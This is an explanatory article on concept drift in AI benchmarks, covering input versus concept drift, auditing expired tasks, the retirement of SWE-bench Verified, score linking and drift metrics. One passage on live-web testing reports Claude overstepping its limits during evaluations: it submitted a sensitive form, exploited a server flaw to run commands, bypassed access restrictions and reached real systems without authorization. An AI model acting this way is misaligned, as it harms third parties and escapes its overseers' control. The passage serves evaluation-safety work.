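# Concept drift in benchmarks: sampling changes to test whether AI systems stay reliable over time

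## What drift means for a benchmark

Concept drift is a change over time in which outputs count as correct for a given input. The term comes from machine learning, where a model trained on last year's data may predict this year's badly. Drift also matters for benchmarks, the sets of tasks and scoring rules that researchers use to compare AI systems. Designers write a benchmark's tasks and answers at one time, but the websites, tools, data and rules those tasks imitate keep changing. Some designers also introduce changes on purpose to test whether a system that works today will still work after the next software update.

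Much of the recent work concerns agents, which are language models that carry out a task in several steps by calling tools, clicking through web pages or querying databases. A tool is a function with a name, a short description and a list of parameters, and that text is usually the only information the agent has about the tool. Editing the text can therefore make an agent fail even when the function still works as before.

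### Concept drift and input drift

Write X for an input and Y for the correct output. At a time t, the joint distribution Pₜ(X, Y) gives the probability of meeting each pair of the two. Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing Concept Drift*, call this joint distribution the concept, so that drift occurs between times t and u whenever

Pₜ(X, Y) ≠ Pᵤ(X, Y).

The joint distribution factors as P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X), where P(X) describes how often each input occurs and P(Y | X) describes which output is correct for a given input. A change in either factor, or in both, can produce drift (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2020, *Learning under Concept Drift*).

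*A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) illustrates the difference with a reader of property news who is looking for an apartment. If a crisis brings more articles about dwelling houses and fewer about holiday homes, the mix of inputs changes, but the reader would still judge each article the same way. Once the reader buys a home and starts planning a holiday, articles on holiday homes become relevant and those on dwelling houses stop being relevant, even though the news feed is the same.

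Researchers have never agreed on names for the types of drift. When P(X) alone changes, the distribution of inputs changes but the correct output for each input stays the same. Researchers call this virtual drift, covariate shift, feature change or input drift, and the last is the plainest name. Gama and colleagues list several incompatible meanings for "virtual drift". They call a change in P(Y | X) "real concept drift", but add in a footnote that the other types are concept drifts too. Strictly, concept drift means a change in P(Y | X), but people also use the term loosely for any change in the data over time.

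Anyone who logs incoming requests can see input drift, but strict concept drift can leave the log looking normal, and people find it only when they check the answers again.

### One booking tool, three changes

Suppose an airline runs an agent with a tool called `book_flight(date, passenger_id)`. A customer asks for a seat on 3 April. The agent has learned, from its training or from notes on earlier sessions, to send the date as 03/04.

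The airline's developers rename `date` to `departure_date`. An agent that sends the old name gets an error message, and it can reread the tool's description and try again. The right outcome is still a seat for that passenger on 3 April.

Now suppose the developers keep the name but switch the format from day-month to month-day. The string 03/04 used to mean 3 April and now means 4 March. The tool accepts the call, books the wrong day and returns a confirmation. In a 365-day year, 221 dates have a day number above 12, and a tool that validates its input would reject those because no such month exists. Another 12 dates, such as 05/05, mean the same day in both formats. The remaining 132 are booked on the wrong day. *Accepted but Wrong* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of programs that language models repaired after software upgrades, similarly distinguishes loud breakages, which raise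 an error, from quiet ones, in which every call succeeds but the result changes.

Neither edit changes what the customer wants or what the airline can deliver. Both are examples of interface drift, a change in how a tool, an API or a screen is presented or called without changing what it can do.

Of the three changes to the airline's system, only the change to the refund rule is concept drift in the strict sense. The airline refunds any ticket that a customer cancels within 24 hours of purchase, and then cuts the window to 12 hours. A customer who asks for a refund 18 hours after buying was entitled to one before the change but is not now, even though the request is word for word the same and no parameter has changed. The correct answer changes only for requests made between 12 and 24 hours after purchase. Webb and colleagues give a closely parallel example, in which a change in tax law changes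 the set of attributes that makes a taxpayer compliant.

A score can also change when the tool and the rules stay the same, because of input drift, a change in the requests the agent receives. Suppose the agent handles 90% of bookings and 60% of refund requests correctly. With 80 bookings and 20 refund requests in every hundred, it succeeds 84 times. If a winter of cancelled flights makes the split fifty-fifty, it succeeds only 75 times, even though it is no worse at either task.

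This sorting depends on how X and Y are defined. If Y were the literal text of the tool call, even the renaming would change the correct output. If X included the airline's current refund policy, the shorter window would be a change in the input, and the rule "apply the policy you are given" would still hold. Lu and colleagues similarly note that hidden, unmeasured variables may cause drift. For the airline, the natural choice is to let X be the customer's request and Y the outcome in the airline's records. The refund change is then strict concept drift, and it is most dangerous to an agent that relies on memory instead of looking up the policy.

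Most agent benchmarks whose designers speak of drift resemble the renaming or the date switch. Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026), in *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, rename parameters, add stale examples to descriptions and add distractor tools, and they require every edit to preserve what the tools mean. Ishmam and Marino (2026), in *TimeWarp*, rebuild three websites in six designs each and keep the goals, data and reference answers fixed. Chen and colleagues likewise hold the business obligation constant while the underlying software changes. This approach is sound because, if the goal and the right answer don't change, any fall in the score must come from the new interface or from chance. But these tests don't cover the refund case. An agent that rereads the tool's description before every call could pass all of them and still apply a 24-hour rule that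 it remembers from last month.

A smaller group of benchmarks does change the right answer.

- In Wang, Lai and colleagues' *AdaExploreBench* (2026), a hidden rule determines which of four actions pays best in each case. Partway through, without notice, one of the factors in the rule gives way to another and a second factor reverses its effect.
- *GLOVE* (2026) includes a shopping task in which yellow satisfies a request for a "warm color" at first and red does so later, with the same instruction and the same screen.
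- Ren and Zhang (2026), in *When Nothing Announces the Change*, alter the databases behind simulated apps between sessions. Agents that reused their stored notes went from 83% success to 18%.

In Ren and Zhang's notation, the rule that maps the state of the databases to the right answer stays fixed, and only the state changes. From the agent's perspective, though, their test is strict concept drift, because the agent sees the instruction but can't see the altered records until it queries them.

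### Unwanted drift and deliberate drift

Drift can also be unwanted or deliberate, and the two call for opposite treatment. Unwanted drift occurs when a benchmark's answers or environment go out of date. Designers introduce deliberate drift, and record what they changed, to test whether a system can handle it.

Unwanted drift can take any of the forms above, including strict concept drift inside the benchmark itself. For *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) rechecked five popular sets of factual questions in July 2025. Depending on the set, 24% to 64% of the questions whose answers change with time had an outdated answer on file. One set from 2023 still gave China as the most populous country, so a model that answered India lost the point. The percentages are approximate, since the automatic lookup behind them was right in about 90% of the cases the researchers inspected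 by hand, but that error rate cannot explain the whole effect.

Tasks can also stop working when websites change. *WebForge* (2026) cites a finding that 12% of a sample of tasks from Mind2Web, a collection of tasks on real websites, expired within one year. Even when each task still works, the mix of tasks can fall behind what users do, which is input drift. *Claw-Eval-Live* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a benchmark can remain reproducible while users turn to other kinds of work.

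When a benchmark's answer is stale, an up-to-date system loses a point, and a system whose knowledge is equally stale may gain one. With deliberate drift, the designers know both states of the world, so they can tell a system's mistakes from their own, provided they revise the answers along with the environment. Ren and Zhang built their test on AppWorld, an existing benchmark of simulated apps, and found that its answers no longer held after they altered the databases, so they recomputed the correct answer for all 3,608 database states. A designer who cut the airline's refund window but kept the old answers would create unwanted drift and mark down the agents that had detected the new rule.

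### What the checker looks at

A checker is the program or judge that decides whether an agent did a task correctly. Whether it still works after a change depends on what it examines.

After the renaming, a checker that compares the agent's call with a stored call would fail an agent that correctly sends `departure_date`, unless someone updates the stored call. Chattopadhyay and colleagues rewrite the expected call in the new parameter names before scoring. A checker that only tests whether the tool reported success would pass the mistaken booking for 4 March. Checking the airline's booking records for that passenger on 3 April is safer because it works under both edits. For the refund window, the checker needs the new rule, whatever evidence it uses.

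The test inputs matter as much as the evidence. A task involving a flight on 5 May cannot reveal the change in date format, because the date is 05/05 in both formats. Chen and colleagues found that checks using only typical inputs accepted 41% of the wrong program repairs in their main test. Adding one input written with reference to the release note cut that to 6.5%.

Designers mix grading methods. In *TimeWarp*, Ishmam and Marino match strings, numbers and lists for 229 of their 231 goals and use a language model to judge the two subjective ones. Li and colleagues inspect logs, the state of the simulated services and the files that the agent leaves behind, and use a model only for questions of meaning. Such judges vary a good deal in reliability. Ishmam and Marino found 98.5% agreement between judge and humans on 200 sampled runs, whereas *WebForge* cites a study of web agents in which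 the figure was 68%. The clear-cut answers in *TimeWarp* probably account for much of the gap. In a drift test, if the judge errs more often on the changed version than on the original, its errors would look like a weakness of the agent.

### Frozen, live and versioned benchmarks

One way designers can respond to a changing world is to freeze the benchmark, keeping its tasks, environment and checker as they were at release. Two teams can then run it a year apart and compare their scores, but unwanted drift builds up in the meantime. Many well-known agent benchmarks are frozen, including WebArena, which runs its own copies of websites in a sandbox.

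A live benchmark runs the agent on the real web or real services, so the environment is always current, though the stored answers may be out of date. But testers can't control that environment. If an airline redesigns its site between Monday's run and Friday's, they can't tell how much of the difference in scores is due to the agent. Ishmam and Marino add that real sites change too slowly and too unpredictably for a systematic study of how agents react.

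A versioned benchmark freezes each release and issues new ones. Li and colleagues build each release from a current ranking of popular agent skills, then permanently freeze its tasks, data and checkers. *RealClawBench* (2026), which takes its tasks from logs of developers working with agents, also proposes fixed releases for leaderboards and later versions that follow demand. Such a scheme needs careful records. *An Executable Benchmarking Suite for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) ties every run to a manifest, a file that specifies the exact tasks and the state of the environment.

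Scores from different releases are still hard to compare. Li and colleagues drop any task that all of their trial models pass or all of them fail. If they apply that rule to stronger trial models next year, they will drop the tasks that have become easy, so a system whose pass rate stays the same may well have improved.

A test of deliberate drift needs at least two environment versions available at the same time. An environment version is one fixed state of the tools, data and screens in which tasks run. The designers run the same tasks in each version and compare the baseline score, which is the success rate on the unchanged version, with the drifted score, which is the success rate on the changed ones. A live site rarely allows this comparison, because once an airline switches its date format, for example, the old version is no longer available.

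## Finding and replacing tasks that have gone out of date

A designer who wants to test how AI systems handle deliberate drift needs a baseline that still works. If a tenth of the original tasks have already broken, the baseline score is too low, and some of the failures on the changed version are unrelated to the change. Designers find broken tasks by auditing the benchmark. Benchmarks without deliberate drift need audits too, because people use their scores to compare models released months or years apart.

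### How quickly tasks expire

The best evidence on web tasks comes from two teams that retried Mind2Web tasks on the live sites. About a year after Mind2Web's release, Pan, Kong and colleagues tried 780 tasks for *WebCanvas* (2024) and found that 96 no longer applied, which is the 12% loss that *WebForge* cites. Roughly a year later, Xue, Qi and colleagues sampled 650 tasks for *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) and put the loss at 47%.

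Decay probably didn't speed up as much as it appears from those numbers. Pan and colleagues had left out every task that mentioned a specific date or time, and such tasks expire first. Xue and colleagues also counted tasks whose stored click path was outdated, even though a person might still finish them another way. As a rough check, *WebCanvas* reports that its team had to fix 18 items in a refreshed set of 542 tasks over three months, a rate of about 13% a year. For web tasks without dates, a loss of around one in eight per year seems a fair estimate.

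Evaluators disagree about how many of the 643 tasks in WebVoyager, a benchmark on 15 live websites, are out of date. In 2024, the makers of Browser Use, an agent framework, dropped 55 tasks they considered impossible. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026), a re-examination of the benchmark, argues that many of the 55 were difficult but possible. But *RMSWeb* (2026) uses the reduced set of 588, describes the missing tasks as outdated, and moves the dates in other tasks forward.

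Factual questions go out of date at very different rates, and a benchmark's age is a poor guide to how many of its questions are outdated. The topics of the questions seem to matter more than their age. Among questions whose answers change with time, Jiang and colleagues found that 37% were outdated in both TriviaQA, from 2017, and TruthfulQA, from 2022. BoolQ and Natural Questions, released within a few months of each other in 2019, had the highest and lowest shares, at 64% and 24%.

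Answers that depend on prices or availability can go out of date within weeks. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets agents 77 everyday tasks, such as finding a backpacking bag for under $75, and checks the claims in each answer against the web pages it cites, as those pages stand at the time of scoring. The average score for the same stored answers fell from 69.0% at first to 63.0% after 20 days and 61.4% after 30. Scores showed no systematic decline when the researchers ran three agents afresh a month apart and scored each run promptly. The tasks stayed usable because they fix the criteria for a good answer but not the answer itself. Comparing agents fairly with this method requires scoring each agent's answers equally soon after its run, because a longer delay will make an agent look worse than it is.

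### Auditing a benchmark step by step

An audit starts with the reference solutions, the stored sequences of actions that once completed each task. Pan and colleagues recorded each action's type, the page element it acted on, the value entered and the position on the screen. Their software replays these sequences on a schedule and reports any failures to a person. The reviewer has to try each failed task by hand, because a replay can fail when the website has only moved a button. Fixing a task took about half as much human work as writing it.

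A successful replay doesn't prove that a task is sound either. If the airline cuts its refund window from 24 hours to 12, the old sequence of clicks may still run to the end even though the stored answer is wrong. The auditor therefore has to recheck every answer that can change with time. Jiang and colleagues used a language model to find these questions, looked up the current answers on Wikipedia or the wider web, and compared them with the stored ones. The designers of KNOWS, a benchmark of web research tasks presented in *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), are more cautious. They list the 23 web addresses and 20 tasks that depend on data from websites and promise to check them by hand at regular intervals. They will switch to automatic checks only once those consistently agree with the manual ones.

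Jiang and colleagues also counted how often each model gave the current answer to a time-sensitive question but was marked wrong because the stored answer was out of date. On BoolQ, this happened to GPT-4o-mini on 17% of the time-sensitive questions and to Llama-3.1-8B on 8%. Because GPT-4o-mini lost points this way about twice as often, an auditor can't correct for outdated answers by adding the same number of points to every score.

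BoolQ also supplies a passage of text with each question, and these passages can go out of date too. Without the passage, Qwen2.5-7B's answers matched current facts slightly more often than they matched the stored answers. With the passage, they matched the stored answers more often than current facts, by 12 percentage points. Following an outdated passage is a mistake if the question is about the world, but not if it asks what the passage says. An auditor has to decide which of the two a task is meant to test before changing the stored answer.

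Once a task has failed a check, the auditor needs to know why. Most failures fall into one of the groups below.

| Fault | How to recognize it | Example from the booking tool | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken environment | A person can't complete the task either | The booking page no longer loads | Restore the page or host a copy; retire the task if the feature is gone |
| Expired answer | A person completes the task, but the right result differs from the stored one | The stored answer still assumes a 24-hour refund window | Update the answer, or compute it when the test runs |
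| Faulty checker | A person gets the right result and the checker rejects it, or a wrong result passes | The checker still looks for the parameter `date` after the renaming | Rewrite the checker and rescore earlier runs |

OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a Linux desktop, has examples of all of these. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes about 300 reported problems that the benchmark's designers collected in the fifteen months after its release. The website speedtest.net had removed the export button that one task required. Booking tasks asked for dates on which nothing was available any more. Other tasks still worked, but their checkers relied on page structures that had since changed. Epoch AI, a research group that later reviewed the benchmark, describes a hotel search whose checker looks for items at exact positions in the page's code, so any redesign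 of the site would make the task impossible to pass.

Some of the faults were present at release. Epoch AI found a spreadsheet task with a stored result of 24.93, but Epoch AI calculated 25.27. It also found a task that asks the agent to zoom out "a little bit" but accepts any reduction, even to an unreadable 10%. An auditor should record whether each fault arose after release, because only those that did help measure the rate of decay.

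The next decision is whether to repair the task, retire it or replace it. XLANG Lab changed the checker instead of the task's wording wherever it could, so that new scores would stay close to old ones. It also extended booking periods from four months to eight or more and moved some tasks from heavily protected websites to similar ones. A repair can easily change a task too much. According to *Emergence WebVoyager*, the company Skyvern changed a request for a five-star cookie recipe into one for a recipe with at least 4.5 stars, which is much easier to find. A task edited that much is a new task and should have a new identifier.

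Finally, the designers should publish the revised benchmark under a new version number, with a list of the changes. The KNOWS designers promise to log every change as a new version and to archive the old ones. XLANG Lab kept a detailed log of its fixes but upgraded OSWorld in place, and people kept using the old name for the new tasks. Epoch AI found that the instructions of about 10% of the tasks had changed again since that update. Someone who reads that a model scored 60% "on OSWorld" may not know which version of the tasks was used.

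Finding and replacing outdated tasks takes a lot of work. XLANG Lab spent more than 400 working hours on checks before the first release, and the later repairs took about ten people two months. Designers can save some of that work by marking volatile tasks when they write them, as XLANG Lab now does with a field in each task's file.

### Why OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified

A benchmark can also lose its value when nothing in its environment has changed. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming problems, each drawn from a real issue in one of 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the issue description and the code from before the fix, and hidden tests check whether its own fix works. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives faulty tests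 and leaked problems as the reasons.

Software engineers reviewed 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 cases, the tests required details that the description never mentioned, such as a particular function name. In 26, the tests checked for features that the description had left out. The rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower, because the engineers looked only at problems that a strong model did not solve consistently. Still, the 82 faulty ones alone make up 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems.

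The evidence of leaks came from prompting models to recall the problems. Given only a problem's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the description and the exact code of the official fix. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 also reproduced fixes from memory. While working on a problem whose tests required a parameter that the description didn't mention, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that it recalled the parameter from the project's later release notes.

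Faulty tests and leaked problems are different from drift in the benchmark. The code in each problem is frozen, so a fix that was correct in 2023 is still correct. The faulty tests were already faulty on the day of release, and leaks change the models, through their training data, but not which fixes are correct. An audit for drift would not have helped, because every reference solution would still have passed its tests. The benchmark instead needs its faulty tests rewritten and its leaked problems replaced with new ones.

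OpenAI advised developers to switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited that as well. As OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents then inspected the code and ran the tests, and a researcher made the final judgment on each task. This process found 200 broken tasks. A separate review by five engineers per task found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

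By then, the best model had passed 80.3% of those public tasks, so if 30% of the tasks are broken, it must have passed some of the broken ones. Weak tests are one likely reason, since they let incomplete fixes through. The engineers named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, while the review by agents found them in only 4.1%. An audit that looks only at failed attempts will tend to miss this kind of fault, so auditors should also check a sample of the passes.

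### Testing on live or frozen sites

Designers could keep most tasks from expiring by freezing the websites, but tests on frozen copies can give misleading results. Pan and colleagues tested models on 40 tasks, both on stored page snapshots and on the live web. MindAct, a model trained on such snapshots, got 44% of the steps right offline, compared with 28% for GPT-4. On the live sites, MindAct reached 26% of the required milestones and GPT-4 reached 41%. The offline test scores agents on following one recorded path, so the two percentages don't measure quite the same thing. MindAct completed three of the 40 tasks online, and GPT-4 completed four. The reversal is a reason to check snapshot results against the live web, but the sample is too small to show how large the problem is.

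Tasks on live websites can fail for reasons unrelated to an agent's ability, such as the blocking of automated visitors, which many sites do. *RMSWeb* had to run 43 dictionary tasks separately because its usual browser settings triggered the site's bot defenses. *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which borrows tasks from two older benchmarks, dropped 12 live tasks because the sites blocked automated access or didn't load. Tasks on frozen copies can fail too. *PersonaCUABench* lost three more tasks because it couldn't reach the server that hosted a replica website.

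A more serious problem is that agents on live sites can do real harm. A successful test of the flight-booking agent on the airline's real website would buy a real ticket. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes unintended actions by the company's model Claude on other organizations' websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. Claude submitted a sensitive form that it should not have submitted, exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact, but it cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*).

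Telling a model that it is in a simulation doesn't make the test safe. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude gained unauthorized access to real systems. Anthropic's first search of its records missed one of them, and the company later widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude was told that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Designers of a frozen environment should therefore block outside connections at the network level and confirm that the block works before running any agent.

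According to Snorkel AI, a partner in the project, OSWorld 2.0 now hosts its own frozen versions of 31 common websites because changes to the real ones made evaluation unstable. Using frozen sites now looks like the only responsible choice for tasks in which an agent buys, sends or deletes something. Live testing still makes sense for tasks that only require reading, if testers restrict what the agent can do and run all the agents in the same period. Designers can also use a small set of these live tasks to detect when their copies have fallen behind the real sites.

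### Comparing scores after tasks change

Replacing expired tasks creates another problem, because the new tasks may be easier or harder than the old ones. Suppose an agent passes 120 of a benchmark's 200 tasks (60%). A year later, after the designers have replaced 40 expired tasks, the same agent passes 132 (66%).

| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| 160 shared tasks | 96 passed (60%) | 96 passed (60%) |
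| 40 replaced tasks | 24 passed (60%) | 36 passed (90%) |
| All 200 tasks | 120 passed (60%) | 132 passed (66%) |

The agent did exactly as well as before on the tasks that both versions share. All 12 extra passes come from the replacements, which are easier than the tasks they replaced. A gap of 30 percentage points between two groups of 40 tasks is more than three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

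Psychometricians, who study how to measure abilities, have long dealt with this problem in school and admissions tests. New editions often repeat some questions from earlier ones. Statisticians use these repeated questions, called anchor items, to put scores from different editions on the same scale, a process known as linking. In the example, the 160 shared tasks serve as the anchors.

The simplest approach is to compare agents on the anchor tasks alone. *Emergence WebVoyager* similarly recommends that maintainers remove any task that becomes impossible and recalculate all earlier scores without it, which they can do only if people have published their results for each task. The correction can be large. Suppose an agent passes 386 of WebVoyager's 643 tasks, or 60%, and fails all 55 that the makers of Browser Use dropped. Its score on the remaining 588 tasks is 65.6%, so comparing that with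 an older score on the full set would give the agent an unfair advantage of more than five points.

Anchor tasks are a biased sample because they are the tasks that didn't expire. After a few rounds of replacement, they may include hardly any tasks about flight bookings or current prices. The anchor score then measures how well agents do on the stable parts of the web, and designers still need the replacement tasks to cover the rest.

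Designers can also try to match the difficulty of the old tasks. Xue and colleagues promise to replace expired tasks in their benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, with similarly difficult ones, and *Mind2Web 2* (2025) makes a similar commitment. Xue and colleagues measure difficulty by the number of steps a person needs, counting tasks with up to five steps as easy and those with 11 or more as hard. This measure has some value, since a simple agent that only ran a web search and opened a result solved about half of the easy tasks and 3% of the hard ones. But tasks with the same number of steps can differ greatly in difficulty, so a trial with several agents would be a better guide.

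If the replacements turn out easier anyway, subtracting six points from every new score would be wrong, because an easier task helps a weak agent more than one that already passes nearly everything. The Rasch model, a standard tool in psychometrics, allows for this. It gives each agent an ability θ and each task a difficulty b, and it sets the odds of a pass, meaning the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing, at

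odds = e^(θ − b).

In the example, the agent's odds of passing were 60 to 40, or 1.5, on the old tasks and 90 to 10, or 9, on the replacements. If we treat all tasks within a group as equally difficult, the replacements multiply the odds by six. A stronger agent that passes 80% of the anchors has odds of 4, so its odds on the replacements should be 24, a pass rate of 96%. It would score 83.2% over all 200 tasks, compared with 80% on the first version. The right correction for this agent is therefore about three points.

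The model assumes that one number can describe an agent's ability, which is doubtful for agents that, for example, fill in forms well but read maps badly. Designers should therefore estimate the correction from several different agents and check whether the results agree.

Linking also fails if the anchors change. Psychometricians use the term item parameter drift when a question's difficulty, or another of its statistical properties, changes over time for reasons other than a change in the test-takers' ability. Suppose 20 of the 160 anchor tasks use the airline's website, and the airline introduces a simpler calendar. The agent used to pass 8 of those 20 tasks and now passes 16, while it passes 88 of the other 140 both times. Its anchor score rises from 96 (60%) to 104 (65%), and a designer who trusted all the anchors would conclude that the agent had improved.

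To detect this, designers can look for anchors whose pass rates have changed much more than the rest. Unlike school examiners, they can also keep an old agent unchanged and run it again. If its pass rate on a task shifts clearly over repeated runs, the task or its checker has changed. The agent should use a model whose weights the designers can store, because companies update and withdraw the models they offer online.

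Rerunning an old agent won't reveal that a task's solution has leaked, because a leak makes the task easier only for models trained after it. A sign of a leak is that a group of newer models does much better on one anchor task than their results on the other anchors would predict. If either check exposes a problem, designers should stop using the task as an anchor, and they should set the threshold for removal before they see which models would benefit.

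When a repaired checker starts to accept correct answers that it used to reject, scores rise although no agent has improved. Epoch AI warns that OSWorld's corrections could create this false impression of progress. XLANG Lab prefers changing checkers to rewording tasks, but that doesn't prevent the problem, because an agent's unchanged work can still receive a different mark. Evaluators can solve this by saving the final state of every run, including the files and database records the agent left behind, and scoring the old runs again with the new checker.

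## Measuring how large a change is

Once the original tasks work, designers can change them on purpose, but they need to state how large each change is. An agent's 20-point drop after a software update is hard to interpret without knowing whether the update renamed one parameter or replaced half the tools. Measuring size also lets designers test different agents on equally large changes and check whether larger changes hurt performance more.

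### Magnitude, duration, path length and rate

Webb and colleagues start from a distance function D(t, u), which gives a number of zero or more for how far apart the data distributions at times t and u are. They build four measures on it:

- Drift magnitude is D(t, u), the distance between the start and the end of a period.
- Duration is u − t, the time the change takes.
- Path length is the total distance covered on the way. To find it, divide the period into short steps and add up the distances from each step to the next. The exact value is the limit as the steps shrink.
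- Rate is the distance covered per unit of time at a given moment. The average rate is the path length divided by the duration.

They leave the choice of D open. Two common choices are total variation distance and Hellinger distance. For two distributions P and Q over the same categories z, the formulas are

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(z) − Q(z)|

H(P, Q) = √( ½ Σ (√P(z) − √Q(z))² ).

Both run from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions that have no category in common.

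Suppose 80% of requests to the airline's booking agent use day-month dates and 20% use month-day dates, and the split then changes to 50% each. The total variation is ½ × (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3, so 30 of every 100 requests would have to switch format to turn the old mix into the new one. The Hellinger distance is √(½ × (0.035 + 0.068)), or about 0.23.

Total variation and Hellinger distance differ most when something rare becomes common. If a previously unused format rose to 30% of requests, the total variation would again be 0.3, but the Hellinger distance would be 0.40. Hellinger distance therefore suits designers who worry about new kinds of input. Total variation is easier to explain, and Webb, Lee and colleagues chose it in *Understanding Concept Drift* (2017) because it is also simpler to analyze and faster to compute.

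Total variation and Hellinger distance are symmetric, so an update and its reversal have the same size. Kullback–Leibler divergence, another popular measure, is not symmetric. In the date example it is 0.19 in one direction and 0.22 in the other, and when a new format appears it is infinite in one direction. Total variation and Hellinger distance also satisfy the triangle inequality, so the distance between two distributions is never greater than the total distance through a third. Without this property, a path length could be smaller than the magnitude.

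Suppose the split moves from 80/20 to 50/50 and back to 80/20 within 30 days. The magnitude over the whole period is 0, even though an agent that adjusts to the current mix has had to adjust twice. The path length, using total variation, includes both moves and is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, so the average rate is 0.02 per day.

Real flight data contain a similar cycle. In records of whether flights arrived on time, *Understanding Concept Drift* reports large changes in the mix of flights from Friday to Saturday and from Saturday to Sunday, but little difference between the first two weeks as a whole. Any measurement of drift magnitude should therefore include the periods being compared.

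Small samples inflate path length. With 100 requests a day and a constant 80/20 split, chance alone makes consecutive days differ by about 0.045 on average. Thirty such comparisons add up to a path length of about 1.35, even though the underlying split never changed. Benchmark designers who set the probabilities themselves can avoid this by computing the distance from those probabilities instead of from a sample.

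### What a single distance can hide

Distances grow with the number of variables compared. Suppose each request has several independent yes-or-no fields, and the share of "yes" in every field moves from 50% to 60%. The total variation is 0.1 for one field, 0.26 for ten fields together and about 0.7 for a hundred. Webb and colleagues prove that adding a variable can never reduce the distance, and warn that with many variables it tends toward 1 and is no longer useful for telling small drift from large. Measured drift will therefore be larger for a benchmark that logs 100 fields than for one that logs ten, even if the underlying change is the same.

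Measuring variables separately and in small groups can show which ones changed. In Australian electricity data, for example, the overall distance jumps on 2 May 1997, when trading between states began. The separate measurements show that the jump came from Victoria's price and demand and the power transferred between states, all of which had been constant in the data until then. The price and demand in New South Wales kept drifting much as before.

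Measuring only one variable at a time would miss changes in combinations of variables. Between May and November satellite images of French farmland, indices of vegetation and water each drifted relatively little alone but a lot in combination with most other measurements.

An average can also hide a change that affects a small group. Suppose 5% of the airline's requests are for refunds between 12 and 24 hours after purchase, and the airline shortens its refund window from 24 hours to 12. The mix of requests stays the same, so the distance between the input distributions is 0. One can measure the change in the correct answers by averaging the total variation between the old and new answers for each kind of request, weighted by how often that kind occurs. The result is 0.05 × 1 = 0.05, which looks minor even though the correct answer has reversed for every customer in the group.

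Giobergia, Pastor and colleagues (2024), in *A Synthetic Benchmark to Explore Limitations of Localized Drift Detections*, studied this problem with simulated loan applications, which a rule approves or rejects based on attributes such as salary and age. They gradually replaced the rule for one randomly chosen subgroup, such as applicants within certain ranges of age and salary, and kept it for everyone else. When the subgroup made up 2% of the applicants, the model's overall accuracy fell by about 2%, but its accuracy within the subgroup fell to 0.

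They also ran four standard drift detectors on subgroups of between 1% and 100% of the data. The detectors were nearly perfect when the drift covered about 10% of the data or more, but none gave satisfactory results on smaller groups because they missed real drift. False alarms stayed about as frequent. The researchers had tuned each detector on this dataset, so untuned ones would probably do worse.

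The average score on an agent benchmark can hide a large effect on a few tasks. If a change makes an agent fail four of 200 tasks it used to pass, the score falls by two points, which chance could easily produce. Designers should record which tasks each change can affect and report the results for those tasks separately.

### Severity and scope

The size of a change depends on how strongly it affects each case and how many cases it affects. Webb and colleagues use "scope" for the share of possible inputs whose correct answer changes. They note that some earlier work calls this share "severity", so the meaning of that term depends on the paper.

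Researchers at Trendyol, a Turkish online retailer, gave severity and scope separate settings. For *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (Pullu, Arslan and colleagues, 2026), they added artificial labels to a table of 137.5 million rows from the company's recommendation system. An old rule labels each row by visual similarity and a new rule labels it by textual similarity. The two rules disagree on about 57% of the rows. Scope is the share of rows exposed to the new rule, and severity is how far the probability of the label moves from the old rule's answer toward the new one's. Once the change is fully in force, its expected magnitude is

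magnitude ≈ severity × scope × 0.57.

This is the same weighted average as in the refund example, because the features in the table never change and only the labels do.

The strong setting had a severity of 0.75 and a scope of 0.60, giving a magnitude of about 0.26. The weak setting had a severity of 0.25 and a scope of 0.10, giving a magnitude of about 0.014. The best detector, which compared features and labels together, flagged 80% of the altered stretches of data under the strong setting and none under the weak one.

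But Pullu and colleagues changed both settings at once, so their results can't show whether low severity or narrow scope made the detector fail. A test could separate the two effects by holding the magnitude constant. A severity of 0.75 with a scope of 0.20 gives a magnitude of 0.086, and so does a severity of 0.25 with a scope of 0.60. If a detector or an agent does much better on one than the other, magnitude alone doesn't explain the difficulty.

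### When the inputs look the same

A simulation can change the correct answers without changing the inputs. Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026), in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, built one from a survey on mental health in technology companies. Their model is a set of equations in which each variable depends on its direct causes and on random noise. A separate classifier predicts whether a respondent has sought treatment. The researchers reduced the effect of "my condition interferes with my work" on seeking treatment by 0% to 50%, in 20 steps. This imitates troubled employees increasingly turning to self-help.

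The classifier's precision, the share of its positive predictions that are correct, started at 0.78. It fell below 0.70, the lowest value the researchers had chosen to accept, for good when the link was about 35% weaker. That 35% is a rough estimate, with a 95% interval of 21% to 44% across 50 repetitions.

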